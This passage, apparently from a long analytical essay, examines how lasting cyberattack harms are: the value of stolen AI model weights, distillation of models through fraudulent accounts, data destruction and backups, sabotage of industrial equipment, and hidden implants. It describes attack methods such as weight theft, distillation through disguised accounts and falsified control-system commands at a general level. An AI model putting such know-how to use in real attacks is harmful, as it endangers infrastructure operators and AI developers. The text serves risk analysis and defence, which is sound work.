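The lag was similar for the first reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched leading American models on several standard tests. A thief who stole o1's weights on the day of the preview would have had about four months before anyone could download a model with comparable results on those tests. Two cases can't establish an average, and the lag may have changed since.

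The timing of the theft matters as well. Let p be the number of months between the completion of a model and its release, L the lag from its release to an equally good open model, and a the model's age in months when the thief has the whole file. The remaining shelf life is

p + L − a

The table assumes that the developer keeps the finished model to itself for three months before releasing it.

| Lag after release | Stolen on completion | Stolen at release | Stolen 3 months after release |
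|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 8 months | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If open models lag by four months, a thief who gets the file on completion has seven times as long to use it before they catch up as one who gets it three months after release. With a lag of twelve months, the earlier thief has less than twice as long. Stealing early therefore gains a thief proportionally more when open models catch up faster.

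For some users, a stolen model loses most of its value even sooner, because they could rent the same model once it is on sale. A law firm that wants help with contracts gains little from a stolen copy except lower bills. The copy is more valuable to someone the developer will not serve, or whose requests it would refuse.

But the lag on benchmarks may understate how long stolen weights stay valuable. Companies that publish open models have good reason to aim for high scores on well-known tests, and their models may be weaker at work the tests do not cover, which could include finding unknown flaws in software or doing AI research. A four-month lag on school-style mathematics would then be a poor guide to how long a developer leads in writing new attack software.

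Developers may also withhold their models' most dangerous capabilities from the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limited its cybersecurity model Mythos to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing and made the Fable model to bring some of Mythos's capabilities to the public, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Someone who stole Mythos's weights would have capabilities that most people could not pay to use. The thief could keep that advantage even if open models matched Fable on every public test.

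This objection seems right about the direction of the error, but it does not provide a better estimate. Even if the advantage in general ability is estimated at four months, the advantage in a particular dangerous skill could be a year or more, or nothing if an open model is already good at that skill. To find out, researchers would have to test open and closed models on the skill itself.

### Copying a model through its answers

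A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it by sending the teacher many questions through ordinary accounts and training its own model on the answers.

The student gains part of the teacher's ability, mostly in the areas the questions cover. The competitor needs a model to train, the hardware to train it on and staff who know how. It then owns a new model with its own weights, which the teacher's developer cannot switch off. It also keeps the collected answers and can reuse them to train later models.

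A model's answers take up much less space than its weights. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or roughly 4.5 gigabytes of plain text, which is less than 0.5% of the terabyte in the earlier example. Answers can also be inexpensive. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, a billion would cost $20,000.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation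 the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had made development much faster and cheaper.

American developers restrict who can use their models, and Anthropic does not allow access from inside China. The agencies described grey-market intermediaries who disguise where requests come from, and pools of paid subscriptions that spread requests over many accounts. Some distillation is therefore an intrusion, because the access is unauthorised, although nobody has to break into the developer's internal network.

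Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a more specific accusation against Moonshot. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had sent nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as its own. Anthropic believed that Moonshot then used the answers for training. Anthropic could see the requests arrive on its systems, but it presumably had to infer what Moonshot did with the answers.

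Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report. None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

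Some independent researchers have also been sceptical of American claims about Moonshot's K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that they saw a lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The advisory came later and gave more detail, including the claim that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

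Some of those details conflict. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but that would not explain how DeepSeek could have used the two American models before their release. The inconsistency is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which model contributed to which, though it does not show that the central accusation is false.

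The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run and noted that it excluded earlier research and experiments. They also cite an outside estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Both points suggest that $5.6 million is not the cost of catching up with American developers.

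It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation than whether they did it, because they also have skilled engineers and techniques of their own. The same difficulty arises with China's fighter jets. Distillation probably helps most when a company is already close to the frontier. If it were enough on its own, any company with a few thousand accounts could produce a leading model.

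The practice also occurs outside China. Engadget reported OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk had admitted under cross-examination to training models at his company xAI on OpenAI's output.

Developers have more control over distillation than over stolen weights, because distillers have to get the model's answers from the developers' own servers. Developers can close suspicious accounts, show less of the model's reasoning or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists among the agencies' recommendations. An honest customer sent to the weaker model by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. These measures also don't affect answers that a competitor has already collected.

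If competitors can distil much of a model's ability within months of its release by querying it, open models will catch up sooner and stolen weights will lose their value faster. But outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so the weights most worth stealing are probably those of models that the developer has not yet released or offers only to a few chosen customers.

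## When is destroyed data gone for good?

An intruder who deletes an AI model's weights may force the developer to pay for the whole training run again. That depends mostly on whether another copy exists that the intruder could not reach.

### Erasure and encryption

On many disks, deleting a file removes only the record of where it is stored. The contents stay until the computer writes something else in the same place, so a specialist can sometimes retrieve them. Overwriting removes the contents, and malware built to destroy data (a wiper) usually overwrites files.

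Encrypted data stays on the disk, and the victim can read it again if the attacker hands over the key, as in Rowe's proposal for reversible attacks. A withheld key may also become available later, for instance when police seize a gang's server, so a victim without backups has a reason to keep the encrypted disks.

If nobody has the key, encrypted data is as lost as overwritten data. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years. The NotPetya malware of 2017 left its victims in this position. It demanded $300 in bitcoin and told victims to send an identification code with the payment, but the code was random, so even the attackers could not have used it to work out the key.

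### Copies that an intruder cannot reach

A backup is a copy of data kept so that the owner can restore the original. South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) distinguishes backups from two related precautions in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), its plan for rebuilding the government's computing. Off-site storage means keeping the backup far from the original, in case the building burns down. Disaster recovery means having a way to restore service quickly, such as a second set of servers that can take over.

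None of the three necessarily stops an intruder, who can reach a distant building over the network as easily as a nearby one. Offline and unalterable copies are much safer. An offline copy is on a tape or disk that is not connected to any network. An unalterable copy stays connected, but the storage system prevents anyone from changing or deleting it before a set date.

Suppose that each copy of an archive has a probability p of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them is

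p^n

If p is 5%, three copies bring the chance of total loss down to 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that a single administrator account can delete every copy, and that an intruder captures this account with probability q. The chance of total loss becomes

q + (1 − q) × p^n

If q is 2%, the chance of total loss is about 2.01%, or 1 in 50. Adding a fourth copy under the same account hardly changes the figure, because almost all of the risk comes from the account. If the owner instead moves one of the three copies to a tape in a cupboard, the chance falls to about 0.11%, or 1 in 890, because an intruder who succeeds now causes a total loss only if the tape also fails.

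### Maersk

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya spread from Ukraine, where attackers had hidden it in an update to a widely used accounting program. It reached Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to Columbia SIPA (2022). The malware combined EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the NSA that exploits a flaw in Windows, with Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory. The passwords let it enter machines already patched against that flaw.

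Maersk's staff found backups of almost all the company's individual servers, made three to seven days before the attack, according to a passage from WIRED quoted in *sobering account of the notpetya cyberattack* (2018). But they couldn't find a backup of the domain controllers, which hold the directory of a network's users and machines and control who can use what. Without the directory, the other backups were of little use.

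Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another. Bekker (2018) quotes WIRED's explanation that this setup had not allowed for all of them being wiped at once. The malware wiped every controller it could reach, so the losses were not independent. If each controller had independently had an even chance of surviving, the chance of losing all 150 would have been about 1 in 10^45.

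One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Sending the controller's several hundred gigabytes to England over the slow connection from Ghana would have taken days, and nobody in the Ghanaian office had a British visa. According to WIRED's account, reprinted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), an employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

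Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The Ghanaian machine was an offline copy only by accident, so Maersk's recovery is poor evidence that copying data between connected servers is enough to protect it.

### CloudNordic

CloudNordic, a Danish company that hosted other businesses' websites and email, lost customer data in a ransomware attack on 18 August 2023. The attackers struck while it was moving servers from one data centre to another. Some of the machines had been infected before the move, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023).

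The attackers used CloudNordic's administration systems to encrypt the disks of every server and both the primary and secondary backup systems. The company said in a statement, which LowEndBox published in translation, that it had seen no sign of anyone copying out large amounts of data. It refused to pay a ransom and could not restore the files itself. SecurityWeek reported that most CloudNordic customers lost everything they had stored there.

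CloudNordic kept a second copy of its backups, but the attackers could encrypt both copies from the same place. Customers could put their websites back up with another host only if they had kept their own copy outside CloudNordic, such as on an office computer.

### The South Korean data-centre fire

South Korea lost government data in 2025 without any attack. On 26 September, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon when one caught fire. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped. The national AI strategy committee reported that the agency had restored 693 of them by 14 November. It moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu and had them working by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

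The largest known loss was G-Drive, an internal storage system where officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes for about 125,000 users. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the government had no backup because it classed G-Drive as large-capacity, low-performance storage, and that an official called the data completely lost. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly suffered most, because its staff had kept all their work there instead of on their PCs.

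The official was too pessimistic. Two employees of that ministry spent four months developing recovery software and used it to restore five million of the ministry's work files, 세계일보 reported in *‘국정자원 화재 유실자료’ 되살린 공무원들*. The other users may not have recovered as much.

State auditors reported in September 2026 that the fire had destroyed both the original and the backup in some systems. Of the 690 backup facilities at the centre, 237 were in the same room as the data they protected, according to 김, in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Only 54 of the 709 systems had disaster recovery, and just seven of those were used to restore services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won,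 including social costs, compared with the centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion.

In October 2026 the government announced that its 76 most important systems would run in two data centres at once, so it could restore them within an hour of a disaster. It also plans to copy the stored data of every system in its Daejeon, Daegu and Gwangju centres by the end of 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

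These measures protect against fire better than against an intruder. A second site that copies every change immediately will also copy a deletion, unless it keeps older versions that nobody can remove. The companies running part of the Daegu centre have already had to choose between the two risks. The agency offered them free space for offline tapes, but they chose a continuous copy sent through a private line to another centre. According to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화*, they argued that staff have to carry tapes by hand, usually about once a month, so a disaster could destroy a month's work. They also argued that a private line gives outside hackers no way in.

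A monthly tape backup is about two weeks out of date on average. An online copy updated over a private line is more current, but the line does not protect it from someone who has taken over an administrator's account at one end. CloudNordic's attackers encrypted the backups through the company's own administration systems. Keeping both kinds of copy costs more, but it would limit the loss to minutes of data after a fire and to a month of data after an intrusion that destroyed everything online.

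### Data that nobody can recreate

A victim with no backup can sometimes get equivalent data from elsewhere. Software is the easiest case, because its maker has other copies. Published laws, court judgments and company accounts usually survive in libraries and on other people's computers. After the Korean fire, officials believed the government's final reports were safe because staff had also filed them in a separate document-approval system. The drafts and notes behind those reports had often existed only on G-Drive.

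Lost observations cannot be collected again, because the events they describe are over. A laboratory can repeat an experiment, but nobody can now measure last winter's snowfall or scan a patient's tumour as it was before surgery. Unfinished research can be partly recovered. The researchers remember the main ideas and can redo much of the work, probably faster than the first time, but they will have forgotten many of their failed attempts and may repeat them.

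If an intruder destroys a trained AI model, the developer can in principle train a replacement if it still has the training data and software. The new model would have different weights and might behave somewhat differently. If the intruder has destroyed the data and software, the developer must rebuild those as well.

Losing ownership records also gives people an incentive to claim more than they had. If a land registry loses its records, owners still have deeds, letters and memories, but some of these will conflict. The registry can collect the claims again, but courts may have to decide between them, and their decisions will not always match the lost records.

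### Records that someone has secretly changed

If an intruder changes records instead of deleting them, even a victim with excellent backups may be unable to restore the originals. Suppose someone enters a land registry's system and transfers 100 of its one million plots to false owners. The registry backs up its records every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. If it discovers the fraud after 60 days, every backup it has contains the false entries.

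Keeping backups for a year would help, but the registry would still have to find out when the changes began. Restoring the last clean copy would also erase 60 days of honest sales, so the registry would have to compare the old and new versions and decide which differences were genuine.

If the registry has no clean copy, it can check entries against paper deeds. It would need to check about 30,000 entries at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 false ones. Finding all of them could require checking all one million entries. At five minutes each, that would take over 80,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people.

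The registry can make tampering easier to detect by computing a digest of its records every day and storing it elsewhere. A digest is a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data it was computed from. It can reveal changes to old records, but not whether an entry was true when it was made. If the intruder uses a clerk's password to record a false sale, that day's digest will match the records because it was computed with the false sale included.

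### How often victims recover

Most published statistics on data recovery come from surveys paid for by companies that sell security products. One of them, Sophos, commissioned *The State of Ransomware 2025*, a survey of 3,400 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Where the attackers had encrypted data, 97% of organisations got data back, and 54% used backups to do so.

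Veeam, which sells backup software, paid for a 2024 survey of 1,200 organisations. On average, respondents expected never to recover 43% of the affected data. This result and Sophos's 97% can both be true, because Sophos counted organisations rather than data, so a company that restored only half its files would be included in the 97%.

Another Sophos survey, from 2024, helps explain why backups fail. Victims said attackers had also targeted their backups in 94% of ransomware attacks, and 57% of these attempts succeeded. Sophos and Veeam both benefit if customers worry about backups, although Veeam would benefit more from a low recovery rate than a high one. The surveys also miss organisations that closed after losing their data, so they may make recovery look easier than it is.

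### What the attacker gains

Destroying data gives the attacker nothing to read, sell or run. CloudNordic's attackers appear to have gained nothing, since they did not take a large amount of data and the company refused to pay. A ransom would have been a gain, but it would have depended on the company wanting its data back.

The US and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military and regarded Ukraine as its main target. Maersk's losses did not obviously help Russia.

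Records that work against the attacker are an exception, because the attacker gains from destroying them. A debtor who erases the only record of a loan may never have to repay it, and a suspect who destroys evidence may escape conviction. They keep these gains if no other copy turns up.

An attacker who is racing the victim gains the time the victim spends restoring or redoing the work. If a research group loses two years of results that it can repeat only at the original speed, its rival gains up to two years. If the group has an offline copy from last week, the rival gains a week plus the time it takes to restore the copy, or more if the attack also damaged equipment that the group must replace.

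## How long does physical damage from a cyberattack last?

Damaged equipment can't be restored from a backup. If an intruder wrecks a turbine, the owner must repair or replace it, so the damage lasts until the parts arrive.

Few cyberattacks have broken the equipment itself. In most well-known cases, the attackers stopped equipment without breaking it, or broke only the small devices that carry commands to it.

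### How a false command can break a machine

An industrial control system reads temperatures, pressures and speeds from sensors, compares them with the values operators have set, and adjusts motors, valves and breakers to match. An intruder who controls it can push a machine past its design limits, for instance by running it too fast or too hot. Stopping a process at the wrong moment can also damage equipment, some of which needs constant cooling. If the intruder also falsifies the readings, operators may see nothing wrong until something breaks.

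In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab, wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only computer commands, in a test called Aurora.

Machines also fail by accident, so engineers add protection that does not depend on the control system. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, and a mechanical governor cuts off the steam to a turbine that spins too fast. Neither is controlled by a computer, so an intruder on the network cannot switch them off. Safety devices that run on software are easier to reach. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the controllers meant to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. Their tampering caused the plant to shut down safely, and nobody was hurt.

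People can also take over from a compromised system. If a false command has opened a breaker, someone can drive to the substation and close it by hand. This requires enough trained staff to reach every site, and a process slow enough for a person to control.

### The Ukrainian power cuts

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers manually, which restored power within about six hours.

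Customers had power again in a few hours, but the distributors took several months to restore their control systems. The intruders had ruined the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators could no longer work the breakers there remotely. More than two months after the attack, WIRED reported that the control centres were still not fully operational and staff were operating breakers by hand. Ukraine's crews were used to manual operation, and a more automated grid with fewer staff might have taken longer to recover.

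A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by disabling one transmission substation. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to damage equipment. They had tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. If that had worked, operators might have damaged the substation themselves when they switched the power back on. The attempt failed because of mistakes in the attackers' code. Slowik inferred the plan from their software, so it is not certain, but it suggests that the attackers intended more harm than the hour's outage shows.

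### The Viasat modems

Around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, an attack cut off tens of thousands of customers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe from a satellite internet service. The intruders had overwritten data in the memory of customers' modems. Viasat, the network's owner, wrote in its *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* that the modems were "not permanently unusable". The company found no damage to their electronics and said a factory reset would fully restore them.

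Viasat nevertheless sent its distributors nearly 30,000 replacement modems, because for many customers replacing a modem was quicker than repairing it. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covers a 2023 talk by the company's security chief, gives a higher total of 40,000 to 45,000 modems knocked offline and adds that thousands never worked again. The two accounts are compatible, because a modem that could have been reset will stay dead if its owner replaces it instead.

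The attack also cut the satellite link to 5,800 German wind turbines made by Enercon. The link stayed down for several weeks, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. Enercon said at the time that the turbines were still generating electricity, although it could not monitor or control them remotely.

Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but those were the first days of the invasion of Ukraine. US and EU officials believed the attackers wanted to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and army. If so, the attackers could have largely succeeded before the first replacement modem arrived.

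### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

At the farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that let grid operators supervise each site remotely, but the farms kept generating power. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, but the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to wipe data throughout the company's network, and security software blocked the attempt.

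The attackers did stop the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026). The operators reset the affected controllers and loaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The plant was undergoing maintenance, so its managers first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They began repairs at about 7.30 a.m., but the intruders stayed in the network until after 10 and could have interfered with machines that staff had just restored. The repairs erased the controllers' logs, so part of CERT Polska's account relies on what staff remembered. One controller, which the intruders had used to get in and then damaged, would not start even after a factory reset.

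### A German blast furnace

An attack in Germany apparently damaged heavy machinery, which none of the first three cases is known to have done. In its annual report for 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described an attack on an unnamed steel mill. The intruders moved from the office network to the production network, where control components began to fail. The operators could then no longer shut down a blast furnace normally, and the plant suffered what the agency called massive damage.

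This account is only a short passage in a government report, and nobody from the mill has publicly confirmed it. The agency did not say when the attack happened, how long the repairs took or whether the intruders meant to damage the furnace. Relining a blast furnace usually takes months, so the mill may have lost months of production, but this is a guess. The case is fair evidence that an intrusion can wreck heavy equipment, but it doesn't show how long the effects last.

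### Stuxnet

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, although neither has officially admitted it.

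The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed. Iran has never published a figure. The estimate relied on reports by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who could count centrifuges but not determine why Iran had removed them. Some would have failed anyway, since Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges a year, or about 800 at the time, according to the journalist Kim Zetter in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014).

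The agency's quarterly reports also show what happened to enrichment.

| IAEA report | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Total low-enriched uranium produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 8,308 | 4,592 | 1,508 kg |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 kg |
| February 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 kg |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 kg |

(The weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the centrifuges process.)

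The number of working centrifuges fell by almost a fifth between August 2009 and February 2010, but production rose. It went from about 85 kg a month in the three months to the end of October 2009 to about 100 kg a month in the next three, and to more than 120 kg a month after that. The remaining machines must have been working better. Ivanka Barzashka used the inspectors' data in a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article to argue that Stuxnet had done little to slow the programme.

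Other estimates of the delay were much longer. In 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Those officials had reason to view the operation favorably, but the inspectors' figures give their estimate some support. Iran had 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and slightly fewer in November 2010, so the number of working machines had no net growth over about 17 months. Without Stuxnet, Iran might have had several thousand more by then.

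Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, took a view closer to Barzashka's in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), treating the damage as limited and temporary. He also disputed the idea that cyberattacks give weak states an easy way to hurt strong ones. He argued that Stuxnet took so much expertise and preparation that it mainly showed what a strong state could do to a weaker one.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare Iran's progress with. Iran was hardly set back compared with its own earlier output, but the delay could have been a year or more compared with what it would have built undisturbed, which nobody can observe. The loss of machines was not lasting, since Natanz had more than 15,000 centrifuges of the same type by November 2013.

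The attackers' lasting gain was therefore time. A year's delay can be valuable if the attacker uses it to negotiate, to prepare a defence or, if the target is a rival's AI project, to get further ahead.

### Spare parts and factories

Natanz recovered quickly partly because it had spare centrifuges. In November 2009, over 4,700 of its installed centrifuges were not enriching uranium, several times the estimated losses. Some may have been idle because they were faulty, but Iran was also making new centrifuges.

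Large power transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near users, are much harder for electricity companies to replace. One can cost as much as $10 million to buy and hundreds of thousands of dollars to move, according to the GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. Designs also vary, so a spare from one substation may not work in another.

The average wait for a new transformer in the United States was 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 (Power Magazine, *Transformers in 2026*). For transformers that connect power stations to the grid, the average was 144 weeks. More recent reports put the longest waits at about four years. pv magazine (2026) gives that figure for high-capacity transformers, citing analysts at PwC, and T&D World's *IEA Report* gives it for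 large power transformers worldwide, citing a survey by the International Energy Agency.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there was no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but waits do vary with size, voltage and manufacturer, and National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* says some orders take less than two years. Even on Tarver's figures, an owner without a spare would wait at least a year.

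Suppose an attack destroys N transformers, the owners have S usable spares, and manufacturers can supply M replacements a year. If N is larger than S, replacing the rest takes

(N − S) / M years

If 30 transformers are lost and six spares are available, replacing the other 24 at eight a year takes three years. The table shows other cases with six spares.

| Transformers lost | 8 replacements a year | 16 replacements a year |
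|---|---|---|
| 5 | Covered by spares | Covered by spares |
| 10 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 30 | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 6.75 years | 3.4 years |

A small attack may therefore do no lasting damage, while one that exhausts the spares can affect the grid for years. In the example with 30 losses, six more spares would save nine months.

The formula assumes that replacements start arriving immediately. If the first one takes 128 weeks, the last of the 24 arrives about five and a half years after the attack. A government could shorten this by giving the victims transformers that factories are already building for other customers, but those customers would then have to wait. M is only the share of output that the victims can get. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US transformer supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand even without an attack.

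The shortage may worsen before it eases. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect that supplies of transformers and other grid equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute US shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). In an April determination, the White House (2026) called the country's capacity to make and install such equipment "dangerously limited". Manufacturers are building more factories, including a Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina that should start production in early 2027 and a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia due by 2028. These would raise M, but demand is growing too.

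No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed 30 large transformers, and apparently none has destroyed even one. Damaged equipment may also be repairable, and the formula applies only to transformers that are beyond repair. In April 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and had the substation working again in 27 days. Even when transformers must be replaced, a grid can often supply most customers before it has replaced them all.

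### Colonial Pipeline and the Syvash wind farm

Johansmeyer contrasts the Colonial fuel pipeline, which was back in service five days after a cyberattack, with the Syvash wind farm, which was still idle nine months after a missile strike. The contrast seems at first to show that damage from cyberattacks is easier to reverse than damage from missiles. By his figures, insurers lost about $10 million on Colonial, while Syvash could cost several hundred million dollars, and he calls the wind farm's loss twenty times as severe.

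In May 2021 a ransomware gang encrypted some of Colonial's business computers, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. To resume deliveries, Colonial had to secure and restore its computers, but its pumps and pipes still worked, whereas the owner of Syvash had broken turbines. The two cases therefore differ in the kind of harm as well as the kind of weapon, and the kind of harm could explain most of the difference in recovery time.

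We can check this by swapping the weapons. A missile that hit only Colonial's office servers might also have stopped the fuel for a few days, until the company had set up new ones. If intruders had somehow wrecked the turbines at Syvash through its control system, the owner would have needed the same replacement parts as after the missile strike, and would still have been unable to begin repairs because Russian forces occupied the area. Occupation would also have delayed repairs to a pipeline.

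Johansmeyer acknowledges several of these complications, including the occupation and the fact that paying a ransom made Colonial's recovery easier. He argues that cyberattacks are easier to reverse even without such help. NotPetya's attackers offered no working way to recover, he points out, yet most victims were largely operating again within weeks. That is a fair reply about the ransom, but NotPetya, like the Colonial attack, damaged data rather than machinery.

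His more defensible claim is that physical damage from cyberattacks has so far been rare and limited. A missile almost always breaks something, but to break anything an intruder has to get past safety devices and usually has to understand the physical process. The average cyberattack is therefore probably easier to reverse than the average missile strike. But a turbine broken by a cyberattack takes just as long to repair as one broken the same way by a missile.

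### Deaths

Death is the one physical effect that no repair or replacement can reverse. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone dying because an intruder sabotaged an industrial control system. The documented cases involve hospitals that lost the use of ordinary computers.

In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

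In an earlier, less clear case, a ransomware attack in September 2020 forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away emergency patients, and an ambulance took a seriously ill woman to another city instead. Doctors there began treating her about an hour late, and she died. Prosecutors considered charging the attackers over her death but concluded they could not show that the delay had caused it, since she might well have died anyway.

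Individual cases like these probably miss most of the harm, because doctors can seldom tell whether a particular patient would have survived with working computers. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Hannah Neprash and two colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. They compared the death rate of US patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with the rate they would have expected without one. The estimate leaves out most younger patients, because Medicare is public insurance mainly for people over 65. It also leaves out anyone who died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere.

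## Can a hidden implant ever be fully removed?

Once an implant is found, the owner can almost always remove it, if necessary by throwing away the infected device. It is much harder to know that no other implant remains, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one. Unlike the damage to a wrecked turbine, which the owner can see, an implant may stay hidden and inactive for years.

### Where an implant can sit

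A computer's software runs in layers. Applications such as mail servers run on the operating system, which starts with the help of firmware in the device's chips. Each layer depends on those below it, so an implant can hide from security programs in higher layers. For example, an antivirus program gets its list of files from the operating system, and an altered operating system can leave the implant's files off the list.

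| Where the implant sits | What removes it |
|---|---|
| An application | Reinstalling the program from a clean copy |
| The operating system | Erasing the disk and reinstalling everything |
| Firmware | Rewriting the chip's contents from outside the device, or discarding the device |
| The chip's circuits | Discarding the device |
| The tools that build software | Replacing the tools, then rebuilding every program made with them |

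In 2018 the security company ESET found malware called LoJax in the firmware of a victim's computer. Neither reinstalling Windows nor replacing the hard disk removed it. The owner had to rewrite the firmware or replace the motherboard.

An intruder who comes in over a network normally can't alter a chip's circuits, because that requires access to the factory or the shipment. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Few companies have the equipment to check their own servers for such chips.

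Removing an intruder also requires closing ways back in other than implants, such as stolen passwords and extra user accounts. Even if the owner replaces every computer, an intruder with an employee's password can still log in.

### Thompson's compiler

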